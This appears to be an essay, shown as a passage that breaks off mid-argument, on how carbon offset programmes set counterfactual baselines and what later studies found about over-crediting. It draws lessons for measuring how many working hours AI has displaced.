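# Counterfactual Baselines for Measuring AI Labour Substitution: Lessons from Carbon Offset Additionality

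## Counterfactual baselines in carbon offsets and in claims about AI and jobs

A carbon offset is a certified claim to have cut greenhouse gas emissions. The buyer, perhaps an airline or a university, keeps emitting and pays the seller for a reduction elsewhere, for example by building a wind farm, leaving a forest standing or burning off methane from a landfill. The trade helps the climate only if the reduction would not have happened without the payment, a condition called additionality. Certifiers therefore have to estimate what emissions would have been without the payment. Measuring how much paid work artificial intelligence has replaced likewise requires an estimate of how many hours people would have worked without the AI.

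*The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change* (Aldy and Halem, 2022) traces offsets to the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which let firms build new plants in areas with dirty air if they offset the new emissions with cuts at existing plants nearby. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol extended the idea to greenhouse gases through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which gave credits to projects in developing countries. Richer countries could count these credits towards their own targets. In 2012, CDM projects generated credits for 350 million tonnes.

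Governments could have paid for many of these projects with plain subsidies. A subsidy to somebody who would have acted anyway wastes money, but an offset payment to the same person raises emissions, because the buyer emits more in exchange for a reduction that would have happened without the payment. Aldy and Halem note that the market calls these credits "paper tons" and the result "hot air".

### The arithmetic of a credit

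The United Nations climate secretariat, which oversees the CDM, states the principle in the UNFCCC's *CDM Methodology Booklet* (2015): a project earns credits for the difference between its expected emissions without the project and the emissions that its monitors record. The full sum also subtracts leakage, meaning emissions that the project pushes to places outside its own boundary. Foresters who let trees stand longer before felling supply less timber, for example, and loggers elsewhere may cut more to fill the gap, a case that appears in the UNFCCC's *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies* (2025). The formula is then:

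credits = baseline emissions − measured emissions − leakage

Rotting waste in a landfill gives off methane. The owner can install pipes and a flare to burn the methane, turning it into carbon dioxide, which does far less damage. Suppose the scheme's baseline is 10,000 tonnes a year (in carbon dioxide equivalent, the common unit for different gases) and the site emits 4,000 with the flare running. The UNFCCC's *Flaring or use of landfill gas*, the landfill method for the newer crediting mechanism under the Paris Agreement, sets leakage at a flat 0.5 per cent of the baseline, here 50 tonnes. The owner receives 10,000 − 4,000 − 50 = 5,950 credits.

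Now suppose the town was about to make the owner install a smaller flare anyway, so the site would have emitted 7,000 tonnes without the offset payment. The payment then reduced emissions by 2,950 tonnes, and the scheme issued 3,000 credits too many, which is called over-crediting. Measurements at the site can't reveal this, because the flare still burns and the instruments still read 4,000.

An error in the baseline changes the credits by almost the same number of tonnes. Because the credits are the difference between two larger numbers, a small percentage error in the baseline can become a very large percentage error in the credits. If a weak flare had cut emissions only from 10,000 tonnes to 9,500, a baseline 5 per cent too high would have doubled the credits, ignoring leakage.

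### The counterfactual and the baseline that stands in for it

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the payment, which in the landfill case was 7,000 tonnes. The baseline is the figure the scheme records and pays against, which was 10,000 tonnes. Much writing on offsets uses "baseline" for both. Gillenwater (2012), in *What is Additionality?*, defines the baseline as the behaviour that would occur without a specified policy, all else equal, so it is the scenario itself rather than an estimate of it. Gillenwater also distrusts the word "counterfactual" because it suggests something contrary to the facts, whereas a good estimate draws on facts from similar cases.

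Gillenwater's main complaint is that offset programmes rely on claims about what would have happened otherwise without specifying what the counterfactual removes. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets*, a more recent journal article, defines business as usual as what the developer would have emitted without the offset revenue. Gillenwater points out that removing the whole offset programme, including every other project in it, gives a different scenario. Without the programme, equipment prices or local laws might also have been different.

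The UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, in force since May 2025, distinguishes the estimate of "business as usual" emissions from the "crediting baseline" used for payment, and requires the crediting baseline to be lower. By default, it must be lower by at least a tenth of the gap between business as usual and the project's emissions, or more where the estimate is very uncertain. If the best estimate of business as usual at the landfill had been 10,000 tonnes, the crediting baseline could have been no higher than 9,400. That margin helps with small errors, but if the true counterfactual were 7,000 tonnes, the baseline would still be 2,400 tonnes too high.

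Researchers can return to a project later and make a better-informed estimate. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, did this for 27 forest projects in six countries. They compared the deforestation forecast in each project's baseline with a later estimate based on observed deforestation at control sites. The later figure is still an estimate, but it draws on what happened to comparable forest in those years.

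### Why no meter can settle a baseline

The obstacle is logical, so better instruments cannot remove it. The statistician Paul Holland described it in a notation that economists and medical researchers now share. Let u be the landfill, Yt(u) its emissions if the owner gets the offset payment, and Yc(u) its emissions in the same year if the owner does not. These are called potential outcomes because, before the decision, either could happen. The effect of the payment is the difference Yt(u) − Yc(u). Once the owner has taken the money, Yt(u) can be measured but Yc(u) never can. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". A more precise gas meter improves the measurement of Yt(u), but the credits depend just as much on Yc(u).

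The effect of an aspirin is the difference between two states of the same person at the same moment, one of which did not occur. In *Causality*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, Imbens and Rubin therefore reject defining an effect as the change from an earlier reading, such as last year's. Someone who takes an aspirin and feels better an hour later has compared two different moments, and the headache might have lifted anyway. A before-and-after comparison can still serve as evidence if we assume that nothing else important changed in between.

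Holland describes two ways round the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that conditions are stable enough for a past or parallel reading to stand in for the missing one. Anybody who flicks a light switch does this when they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The assumption is almost as safe for a few offsets. Gillenwater's example is methane from abandoned, isolated coal mines. Where no law requires the owner to capture and flare the gas, doing so brings no benefit except the credits, so one can say with some confidence that the owner would not have done it without them. Living landscapes are much harder to judge. *Why carbon offsets may fail in complex systems* uses projects in Brazil and India to argue that so many interacting causes affect the carbon there that one often cannot attribute a change to what the seller did.

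Holland's other approach is statistical. It estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one unit. The average of Yt comes from units that received the treatment and the average of Yc from units that did not, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how units ended up in each group.

### The same sum for hours of work

Imbens and Rubin allow a unit to be a firm, and the labour version of the formula follows directly:

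displaced hours = baseline hours − actual hours

Displacement here means the paid hours that people lose, or are never offered, because AI does tasks they would otherwise have been paid to do. (What counts as AI doing a task is a separate difficulty.) Suppose an insurer's claims staff worked 200,000 hours last year and 150,000 this year, after the insurer brought in an AI system. With last year as the baseline, AI displaced 50,000 hours. If claims rose by 10% this year, the staff would have needed 220,000 hours without the system, so AI displaced 70,000. If the insurer instead lost a quarter of its customers, the staff would have needed only 150,000 hours anyway, so AI displaced none. Payroll records would be the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to tell which estimate is right.

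Leakage also affects estimates of AI labour displacement, but in the opposite direction. If an insurer ends a contract with an outside call centre because software now answers the calls, the insurer's own payroll does not fall. The hours are lost at the call centre, so the formula understates displacement. A correction would have to add those hours, whereas the offset formula subtracts leakage.

Gillenwater's question about "otherwise" is harder to answer for AI than for a landfill. The alternative scenario might be one in which only this insurer lacks its AI system, or one in which no insurer has such a system. In the first, the insurer may well lose business to its competitors and need fewer staff than it has now. The two scenarios give different baselines, and in some cases displacement of opposite sign. Imbens and Rubin illustrate the underlying difficulty with aspirin. If one person's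 untreated headache leads to complaints that keep another's headache going, each person's outcome depends on what both of them took. Firms that compete for the same customers routinely affect each other's outcomes in this way.

Demand for the figure is growing nonetheless. Legislators may need it as a base for automation taxes, and *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a class of such taxes that employers would pay. Labour departments are starting to collect it, and a law that takes effect in July 2027 will require California's to publish quarterly summaries of technological displacement (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). In Congress, a senator from each party is pressing government statisticians for better data on AI and the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

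### Who gains from a wrong baseline

In both settings the party with the best information about the counterfactual also has a stake in the answer. The Offset Guide, a website on carbon offsetting, observes that only the developer knows whether the prospect of credits was decisive, and that every developer has an incentive to argue that it was. An offset seller gains from a baseline that is too high, because each extra tonne in the baseline is another credit to sell. Gillenwater notes that both buyer and seller tend to benefit when a non-additional project is approved, so a third party has to protect the quality of the credits.

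A firm that pays tax on displaced hours has the opposite interest, because it gains from a baseline that is too low. It can plausibly argue that demand was falling, that the posts were due to go, or that the staff would have left. A firm that wants to impress investors may prefer a high baseline and credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, since efficiency sounds better than lost customers. One company could have both motives in the same year, the first when dealing with the tax authority and the second when dealing with investors.

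There is a hint in the American figures that employers' answers about AI depend on who is asking. Since 2025 New York has asked employers to disclose on their mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, and in the year after the change no notice cited it. Over the first eleven months of 2026 the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts for which AI was cited, 21 per cent of all the cuts in its tally. Giella, who reports both numbers, allows that AI may not be driving layoffs in New York or that employers may not be reporting accurately. The counts cover different places and different kinds of statement, so the gap between them proves little about employers' motives.

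The reversal also undermines offset programmes' safeguards. When several scenarios are plausible, the UN baseline standard requires the most conservative one, meaning the one with the lowest emissions. A tax authority that also chose the lowest plausible baseline would resolve every doubt in the taxpayer's favour. If it chose the highest instead, it would tax some firms on hours that nobody would have worked.

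An advantage of a tax over an offset is that the parties want different answers. Courts already rely on counterfactuals in single cases where the parties' interests conflict in this way. Imbens and Rubin point to the "but-for" rule in damages, which awards the injured party the difference between their actual economic position and the one they would have had but for the harm. Plaintiff and defendant each have reason to attack the other's estimate. Although the counterfactual still can't be observed, this makes the estimate usable for settling a dispute, at considerable cost per case.

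### One firm or many

Some uses need a figure for one firm, while others need only an average over many. Taxing an employer in proportion to the hours it displaced requires a figure for that employer, as does telling a particular group of workers that they lost their jobs because of AI. These figures are subject to the problem of small differences. If a firm with 5,000 staff has replaced the work of 100, a baseline that is off by 2 per cent can show no displacement or twice the true amount.

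Holland's statistical route lets a researcher estimate whether AI is reducing employment in customer service without learning what happened at any one company. Baseline errors that vary randomly between firms tend to cancel. If the baselines for 100 firms of similar size are typically off by 10 per cent, some high and some low, their average is off by about 1 per cent. Errors don't cancel this way if they share a direction, or if their size affects which firms are in the sample. *Causal Carbon* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) uses potential-outcomes notation to analyse the second problem in forest offsets, and shows that even small measurement errors can distort the market when landowners choose strategically whether to enrol.

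Payments can also be based on averages if they go to a body large enough to have an average. Gillenwater describes American programmes in which electric utilities earn credit for helping their customers save power. Some customers would have saved it anyway, but regulators have not needed to identify these free riders, because they treat the utility as the single actor and adjust its total credit statistically. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Representative Greg Casar in August 2026, that would tax AI tokens, the units of text that models process, to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. That condition concerns the whole economy and does not depend on any employer's baseline.

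Adding up the figures for individual firms does not give the figure for the whole economy. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) models what happens when offset payments change prices and output in other markets, and finds that the accounting for offset projects can then diverge from the actual change in emissions. AI could affect employment in a similar way. An insurer that uses AI to cut its prices may take customers from a rival that doesn't use AI, and the rival then lays off staff. A count of displaced hours at firms that adopted AI would miss those layoffs. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would be even less accurate, because it would treat the rival's reduced workforce as the level of employment without AI.

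## How offset programmes certified additionality and what later studies found

Offset programmes issue credits project by project, so they can't rely on an average effect across many projects. For each wind farm or forest reserve, someone has to decide whether it would have gone ahead without the credits and then set a baseline in tonnes. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) adopted a standard procedure for this in October 2004. Other programmes used simpler rules, such as lists of approved technologies or regional averages. Researchers have since re-examined more than two thousand projects, using other methods to estimate what would have happened without the credits.

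### One wind farm through the test

CGN Wind Power's *CGN Inner Mongolia Zhurihe Phase I Wind Farm Project* (2012) is the application for an ordinary Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) project. The developer revised the application after registration because it had changed the turbines. The farm, in northern China, has 25 2-megawatt turbines, and the developer expected to sell about 124,000 megawatt-hours a year to the regional grid. The application followed a 2008 version of the CDM's procedure for demonstrating additionality. The current version, the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012), has the same four main steps and an optional opening step for projects that are the first of their kind.

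Before taking the steps, the developer had to show that it had considered the credits before committing its money. A feasibility study in August 2007 found that the farm would earn too little. The company decided in October to apply for credits, signed a contract to sell them in January 2008, and ordered the turbines in March. These dates show that the company knew about the credits in time, but not that it needed them.

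The developer then listed the realistic ways of supplying the same electricity and ruled out those that were illegal or impractical. A fossil-fuel plant with the same yearly output would have had a capacity of about 22 megawatts, and Chinese rules forbid coal plants of less than 135 megawatts in areas that large grids serve. Solar, geothermal and biomass plants cost too much, and the district had no water for hydropower. The remaining options were to build the same wind farm without credits, or to build nothing and let the grid's other power stations meet the demand. The developer ruled out the wind farm without credits because it would be unprofitable, so the grid became the baseline. The result therefore depended on the profit calculation in the next step.

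That calculation compares the project's internal rate of return, roughly the yearly interest an investment earns over its life, with a benchmark for a normal return in the industry. CGN Wind Power took its benchmark of 8 per cent from a 2002 rule of the former State Power Corporation of China. It calculated that the farm would return 6.11 per cent without credits and 8.04 per cent with them. The CDM also requires a sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies the main assumptions to check whether the conclusion still holds. With 10 per cent more output, or a 10 per cent higher electricity price, the return without credits rose to 7.63 per cent. It would have reached the benchmark with 12.5 per cent more output, or with construction costs 13.6 per cent lower.

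A 12.5 per cent higher electricity price would have raised the wind farm's return about as much as the credits did, so the developer in effect valued the credits at about an eighth of its electricity sales. If the site had been somewhat windier than forecast, the farm would have passed the benchmark without credits.

Critics attacked this step in similar applications. CDM Watch's *Comments on the proposed CDM project* (2010) concerns another Inner Mongolian wind farm, of 49.5 megawatts, whose developer had used the same 2002 benchmark and calculated a return of 8.07 per cent with credits. The campaigners pointed out that China's economy had changed a great deal since 2002 and that turbine prices had risen since the feasibility study. The true return with credits was therefore probably below the 8 per cent benchmark, yet the company was going ahead, so they concluded that the benchmark had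 probably not guided the investment. They could not check the calculation because the developer had published neither its spreadsheet nor the feasibility study.

CDM Watch also warned that developers could make a farm look unprofitable by understating its load factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it delivers. At a load factor of 30.9 per cent instead of 26.6, this farm would have reached 8 per cent without credits. But nine of the ten CDM wind farms the group checked in Inner Mongolia had delivered less electricity than their developers forecast, so this objection is weaker than the one to the old benchmark.

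CGN Wind Power skipped the next step, barrier analysis, because the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) lets developers choose between that and investment analysis. Developers who choose barrier analysis must show that something other than low profit would prevent the project, such as a lack of trained maintenance staff. The same barrier must not prevent at least one alternative to the project, and the CDM must help to overcome the barrier. Barata (2016), in *Carbon Credits and Additionality*, a technical note for the World Bank, doubts that anyone can apply this test objectively. Regulators have no clear way to judge how much local opposition counts as a barrier. It also isn't obvious how a tradable credit would inform firms that don't use a technology because they don't know about it.

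Finally, the developer checked whether similar projects were already common without credits. CGN Wind Power found only two comparable wind farms in Inner Mongolia outside the CDM, dating from 1997 and 2004, and both had received government support that was no longer available. All the others had CDM registration or were applying for it. According to the application, China's total wind capacity more than doubled in 2006 and again in 2007. But the rules exclude CDM projects from the comparison, so wind power can count as uncommon practice even during rapid growth if nearly every developer applies for credits.

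### From electricity to tonnes

Having passed the test, the developer had to turn electricity into tonnes of carbon dioxide. It multiplied the farm's output by an emission factor, which measures how much the grid emits for each megawatt-hour that the farm replaces. A new wind farm lets existing plants burn less fuel, and it also makes some new plants unnecessary. The Chinese authorities had published a figure for each effect in the North China grid: 1.1169 tonnes per megawatt-hour for the fossil-fuel plants already running and 0.8687 for the most recent additions. CDM rules give existing plants a weight of 75 per cent for wind projects:

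0.75 × 1.1169 + 0.25 × 0.8687 = 1.0548 tonnes per megawatt-hour

123,962 megawatt-hours × 1.0548 = 130,755 tonnes a year

The developer counted no emissions from the farm itself and no leakage, so it expected 130,755 credits a year. The factor was fixed for seven years, after which the developer would have to recalculate it. The electricity meter at the substation had to be accurate to within 0.5 per cent of its full scale. But even with an accurate meter, none of the credits represented a real cut in emissions if the company would have built the farm without them.

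An outside auditor checks each application before the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) registers the project. The UNFCCC's public entry for the wind farm (2008) lists DNV, a certification company, as the auditor and shows a 30-day public comment period. The CDM instructs auditors to assess the reliability of all the data and assumptions and to record what they checked. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that often rejects applications risks losing business.

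The board also intervened sometimes. It reviewed this project because its electricity price, 0.51 yuan per kilowatt-hour, was lower than some earlier farms had received. In the revised application, CGN Wind Power calculated that the return would be only 7.01 per cent even at 0.54 yuan, the highest price the board recognised for Inner Mongolia.

### What researchers found about wind farms

Two large studies tested this procedure by comparing farms that received credits with farms that did not. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), a review of such evaluations, summarises the Chinese study, by Chan and Huenteler, which covers 2,051 wind projects, 1,494 of which obtained CDM finance in China between 2007 and 2012. If the CDM had selected farms that needed the money, those farms should have been less profitable,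 before counting credits, than farms that companies built without it. Chan and Huenteler found no statistically significant difference. CDM farms did use larger turbines and more foreign technology, and they were slightly more likely to open up new areas, but those benefits count as effects of the CDM only if the farms were additional.

A result of "no significant difference" does not prove that no farm needed the credits, because some may have needed them without shifting the average enough to be detected. The Indian study avoids this weakness by looking for individual farms that clearly did not need support.

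Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, used data on more than 1,000 Indian wind farms to compare CDM farms with farms built without credits. They found that at least 52 per cent of approved credits went to CDM farms that were more attractive investments than a farm built without credits, for example because the site was windier or closer to an electrical substation. If an investor was willing to build the worse farm unaided, the better one would very likely have been built unaided too. The figure is a minimum because a CDM farm may also have needed no help even if the data included no worse farm built without credits.

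The inference could fail if the owner of the less attractive farm had cheaper loans or some other advantage that the data do not capture. India was still a fair place for the test because people had expected the CDM to increase wind development there, as Calel and colleagues explained in a 2021 version of the paper. Mines Paris' *2026 AEJ Best Paper Awards* (2026), an announcement of a prize for the study, puts the extra emissions from these credits at up to 28 million tonnes and gives a worldwide extrapolation of 6.1 billion tonnes. The worldwide figure deserves much less confidence because it extends a result about one technology in one country to all kinds of offset.

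### Past trends and reference areas in tropical forests

Forest projects need a different kind of baseline because they have no output to multiply by a factor. In REDD+ schemes, a developer protects a forest and earns credits for the trees that others would have cleared. Verra, a non-profit that certifies many of these projects, had four main methods for estimating that loss. In each, the developer chose a reference area, measured how fast it had lost forest, and used that rate to predict the loss in the project area. The project earned credits for the difference between the predicted loss and the loss that satellite images later showed.

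The methods differed in how closely the reference area had to resemble the project area. Two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be within 10 per cent of the range the developer observed in the project area. Another allowed 20 per cent, and one set no such requirement. The developer could often also choose how to project the trend, for example with a historical average or a fitted curve.

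Independent evaluators instead wait until the years in question have passed, then measure deforestation in unprotected forest that resembled the project area at the start. Some use matching, which pairs each small plot inside the project with an outside plot that has similar slope, accessibility and past forest loss. Others use a synthetic control, a weighted average of outside areas whose deforestation followed the same path as the project area's before the project began.

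*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six such evaluations, covering 44 projects, or 45 per cent of the REDD+ projects producing credits by 2020. Thirty-six of the 44 had less deforestation than their comparison areas. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 42 projects for which the team could calculate a margin of error. Eight projects lost more forest than their comparison areas, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

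Swinfield and colleagues found that the projects' certified claims of forest saved were, in total, 10.7 times the independent estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. The average project overstated its effect by a factor of 4.1. The overall ratio is higher because the nine largest issuers account for much of the excess, and without them it falls to about 4.0. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru saved more forest than they claimed.

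In the 17 projects with the fullest data, the median certified saving was 0.95 per cent of the forest each year, compared with 0.18 per cent in the evaluations. In a forest of 100,000 hectares, that would be 950 hectares a year compared with 180.

Some people in the industry reject these results, partly because evaluators use global satellite maps, which might miss clearings that a developer's locally trained maps would detect. Missed clearings in the comparison areas would make the projects look less effective than they were. Swinfield and colleagues tested this objection in 36 projects. Inside the project boundaries, the global map recorded more deforestation than the developers had, with a median of 0.26 per cent a year against 0.17. When the researchers counted only lasting losses and included degraded forest, the two sources did not differ significantly. They could not repeat the test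 in the reference areas because developers had not reported deforestation rates there. This leaves a small gap, although the map would be unlikely to detect clearings inside a project but miss them in similar forest nearby.

The industry also objects, correctly, that evaluations of the same project disagree. Probst and colleagues compared the results of two research teams that had assessed the same 26 projects. One team concluded that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 per cent, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated (r = 0.4). Because both teams found that most of the credits were not real, the evidence is good enough to judge the programme, but it is poor for deciding how many credits a particular forest should have received.

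Evaluators can match forests only on characteristics they can observe, and the synthesis uses travel time to healthcare in 2019 as a rough proxy for the land's commercial value. One of the six evaluations found that a hidden factor would have to be several times stronger than the most influential observed factor to overturn the findings. The synthesis also shares authors with five of the six evaluations, so they are largely reviewing their own work.

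*Carbon (Ac)Counting*, an Eos news report from October 2025, describes a study that compared 66 project units in 12 countries with synthetic controls. Deforestation fell significantly in 32 per cent of the units, while 17 per cent had more deforestation than their controls. Real forest protection backed only 13.2 per cent of the credits. The sample probably overlaps with the 44 projects in the synthesis, so this is partial confirmation at best.

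### Regional averages in California

California allows companies under its emissions cap to cover a limited share of their obligations with offsets. Many of these come from "improved forest management" projects, in which the owner of a managed forest promises to keep more carbon in the trees, usually by cutting less. The baseline is often the regional average carbon per hectare for that type of forest, so an owner whose land holds more than the average can earn credits for the difference, whatever they had intended to do with the forest.

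This approach removes much of the developer's discretion and lowers the cost of processing applications. It also allows a forest that already held more carbon than its neighbours to earn credits with no change in management. Probst and colleagues describe two studies that looked for such a change. Stapp and co-authors compared 90 projects across the United States with similar land outside the programme and found no significant effect over the first five years. Some kinds of owner, such as timber investment firms, cut less than before, while others cut more. Harvest rates on the participating land had also been lower for decades before it joined. Coffield and co-authors studied 16 projects in California and found no faster build-up of carbon after enrolment and no fall in logging.

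An earlier study by Badgley and co-authors, covering 72 projects in the same programme, also found systematic over-crediting. It supports the conclusion of Probst and colleagues, but they left it out of their totals because they could not convert its results into their own measure. The problem extends well beyond California, because credits issued under the state's rules make up more than three-quarters of all credits worldwide from this type of forestry.

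Five years may be too short to see an effect, because a promise to cut less might make no difference until the trees reach harvesting age. But the programme issued credits during those years for carbon above the baseline, so the lack of measurable change is still a serious finding.

### Positive lists, performance standards and measured fuel

Some programmes avoid judging individual projects. A positive list names types of project that automatically count as additional. Under a performance standard, a project qualifies if it does better than a fixed threshold. Barata gives the example of a scheme in the north-eastern United States in which energy-saving measures qualify only if they have reached less than 5 per cent of their market. The CDM put very small projects on a positive list because they face such high costs that few would happen unaided.

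Such rules require the regulator, rather than the developer, to establish once for a whole class that hardly anybody in it would act without the credits. Barata considers this safe for narrow classes but warns that wider ones will let in projects that need no help. Thresholds also go out of date. A technology that is rare when the regulator writes the rule may be spreading quickly because its price is falling, and the programme will then credit purchases that people would have made anyway.

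The best candidates for a positive list are projects whose only income is the credits, such as those that destroy industrial waste gases. HFC-23 and SF6 are extremely powerful greenhouse gases, and a factory has no commercial reason to destroy them unless a law requires it. Additionality is therefore very likely, yet Probst and colleagues estimate that only 68 per cent of the credits for HFC-23 and 16 per cent of those for SF6 represented real emission reductions. The error was in the baseline quantity of gas, which some plants raised once the gas earned them credits. A project can therefore be additional and still receive credits for more reductions than it achieved.

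Quantities are also hard to estimate in cookstove projects. Developers give households more efficient stoves and claim credits for the wood saved. The savings depend on how often people use the new stove and whether they also keep using the old one. Most methods rely on laboratory ratings of the stove and on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants.

In one Indian project, a research team randomly chose 96 of 187 households to receive a new stove. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much wood they used, and 40 per cent of the households with a new stove kept using the old one. A wider study recalculated the savings for 51 projects using published research on stove use and fuel, and concluded that 10.9 per cent of the claimed reductions were real. It did not examine whether the projects were additional.

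Probst and colleagues report that the method with the lowest risk of over-crediting in that comparison came from the Gold Standard, a non-governmental certifier. It requires the developer to meter the stove or its fuel directly. Metering helps here because much of the error concerned how people used their stoves, which an instrument can record, but it would not have helped with the Chinese wind farms.

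### How much of the total was real

Probst and colleagues compare results for these project types using what they call the offset achievement ratio. They multiply a project's additionality, a number from 0 to 1, by its real reduction in tonnes, then divide by the credits issued. A ratio of 50 per cent means that half the credits correspond to real reductions. Their average for each type gives more weight to projects that issued more credits.

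| Project type | What the later studies compared | Projects studied | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | Profitability of farms with and without credits | 1,494 with credits | No significant effect, counted as 0% |
| Improved forest management (US) | Logging or carbon on enrolled land and similar land | 106 | No significant effect, counted as 0% |
| Cookstoves | Developers' assumptions and published research, plus one randomised trial | 52 | 11% |
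| SF6 destruction | Waste gas with and without an incentive to produce more | A handful of plants | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | Forest loss in projects and in similar forest outside | 48 | 25% |
| HFC-23 destruction | Waste gas with and without an incentive to produce more | A handful of plants | 68% |

Overall, they estimate that less than 16 per cent of the credits were real. Their rounded totals (812 million unsupported credits out of 972 million) imply slightly more than 16 per cent, but the difference is too small to matter.

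The first review estimated that 25 per cent of avoided-deforestation credits were real, well above the roughly 9 per cent that the later synthesis implies. The two reviews draw on different evaluations and projects, and the findings of individual studies vary widely. In the first review, one team's work implied that 8 per cent of the credits were real and another's implied 42 per cent.

Defenders of crediting can reasonably object that the evidence covers only part of the market. The 14 studies behind the 16 per cent figure evaluated 2,346 projects, but 1,966 of these were Chinese or Indian wind farms. The calculation covers 19 per cent of all credits issued by the main programmes. The reviewers found no study of waste management (which includes landfill methane) or industrial manufacturing (which includes mine methane) that met their standards. Some projects in those sectors have no income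 except credits and may well be better than average. Because the 14 studies are not a random sample, the 16 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for the remaining four-fifths of the market.

The review also includes 51 studies of similar activities that earned no credits, such as stove programmes run by charities or governments. Probst and colleagues used these to interpret their results but excluded them from the 16 per cent figure. Only 9 of the review's 65 studies were randomised trials, and most of those were of cookstoves.

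A second objection concerns the zeros in the table. The studies of wind power and American forestry found no significant effect, and the reviewers recorded this as zero. Some projects of both types may have had an effect, so the true total could be somewhat higher. But even if a quarter of the credits in both categories had been real, as in avoided deforestation, most of the credits in the sample would still be unsupported.

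In response to concerns about coverage, Probst and colleagues say that research that did not meet their criteria also points to quality problems in many of the missing project types. They also left out some sources of error, including fires that later destroy credited forests and two projects claiming the same reduction. They therefore call 812 million a lower bound, which is right for the number of bad credits because any found elsewhere would add to it. The share of bad credits in the unstudied part of the market remains unknown.

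### Reforms up to late 2026

Some certifiers responded by excluding the weakest project types. Verra and the Gold Standard stopped accepting new wind power projects in most countries, although Probst and colleagues note that a newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, still admitted them. In 2023 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a private oversight body, published its Core Carbon Principles as a quality label for credits. In August 2024 it refused the label to credits from the existing renewable-energy methods because their additionality tests were not strict enough. That decision is consistent with the evidence from China and India, but the Council was judging the rules and did not measure what projects under the approved methods achieve.

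The Paris Agreement's new crediting mechanism, under Article 6.4, relies partly on the safety margin described in the previous section. This margin is normally at least a tenth of the gap between business as usual and the project's emissions. The minimum margin would have cut the Inner Mongolian wind farm's yearly credits from 130,755 to about 117,700, but if the farm was not additional, none of the remaining credits would have represented a real reduction. A forest project that overstated its effect by the average factor of 4.1 would still have overstated it by a factor of about 3.7.

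Better estimates would help more than a bigger margin, and the main reform for tropical forests is meant to provide them. Under two newer methods, Verra's VM0048 and the ART TREES standard, developers no longer choose a reference area. The baseline starts from the average deforestation rate across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. Data providers with no financial stake in the number of credits do the calculation. In November 2024 the Integrity Council approved both methods for its label.

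Swinfield and colleagues call this a substantial improvement but doubt that it is enough. The method still relies on the near future resembling the recent past. When researchers compared forecasts of this type with what later happened in jurisdictions without any such scheme, the forecasts were wrong by as much as 100 per cent. These errors would average out if jurisdictions joined at random, but a government that expects deforestation to fall anyway has more reason to join, and it would then receive too many credits. VM0048 also lets individual projects use forecasting models to divide the jurisdiction's baseline among themselves, which brings back some of the old uncertainty.

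The alternative is to update the baseline during the project instead of fixing it in advance. At each payment date, the certifier uses the independent evaluators' techniques to compare the project with similar land outside it, and issues credits for the difference. Swinfield and colleagues recommend this for forest protection and point out that it need not delay payment, since developers already wait for measurements inside the project. Certifiers have begun to adopt it for tree planting and improved forest management, but they had not done so for avoided deforestation, probably because developers would be unable to predict their income and existing projects would look worse.

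The evidence that reform works comes mostly from narrower changes. Metering improved the cookstove estimates. A newer CDM method for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants probably issues fewer credits than the plants' reductions justify, according to Probst and colleagues, whereas earlier versions carried some risk of issuing too many. The CDM also tightened its rules for HFC-23, but most plants stopped issuing credits for lack of demand before they used the new rules, so nobody can tell how well those rules worked.

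There is little evidence yet on the larger reforms. All 44 projects in the deforestation synthesis used the old methods, so its results cannot show whether the new jurisdictional baselines are accurate. More encouragingly, one of Verra's existing methods would have produced figures for four of the projects that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates. Swinfield and colleagues expect any accurate method to result in far fewer credits, and say that prices will have to rise if the credits are to pay for the forest protection they represent.

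## Why offset baselines erred in the sellers' favour

Random errors would have given projects too few credits about as often as too many, but only 3 of the 44 projects in the forest synthesis saved more forest than they claimed. Sellers helped set many of the baselines, and some factories changed how they operated to earn more credits. Even if every developer and auditor had been honest, credits could still have exceeded reductions because sellers chose whether to take part.

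### How selection turns balanced errors into false credits

Suppose 100 projects can each cut their emissions by 10 tonnes at a cost of 8 a tonne, and a one-tonne credit sells for 10. If every baseline is right, all 100 join, each makes a profit of 20, and the scheme issues 1,000 credits for 1,000 tonnes of cuts.

Suppose the certifier makes honest mistakes. Half the baselines are 20 tonnes too high and half are 20 tonnes too low, so the average error is zero. A project with a high baseline cuts 10 tonnes, claims 30, and earns 300 at a cost of 80. A project with a low baseline would still be 10 tonnes above its baseline after the same cut, so it would earn nothing and stays out. The scheme issues 50 × 30 = 1,500 credits for 50 × 10 = 500 tonnes of real cuts. Once buyers have emitted 1,500 tonnes against those credits, total emissions are 1,000 tonnes higher than they would be without the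 scheme.

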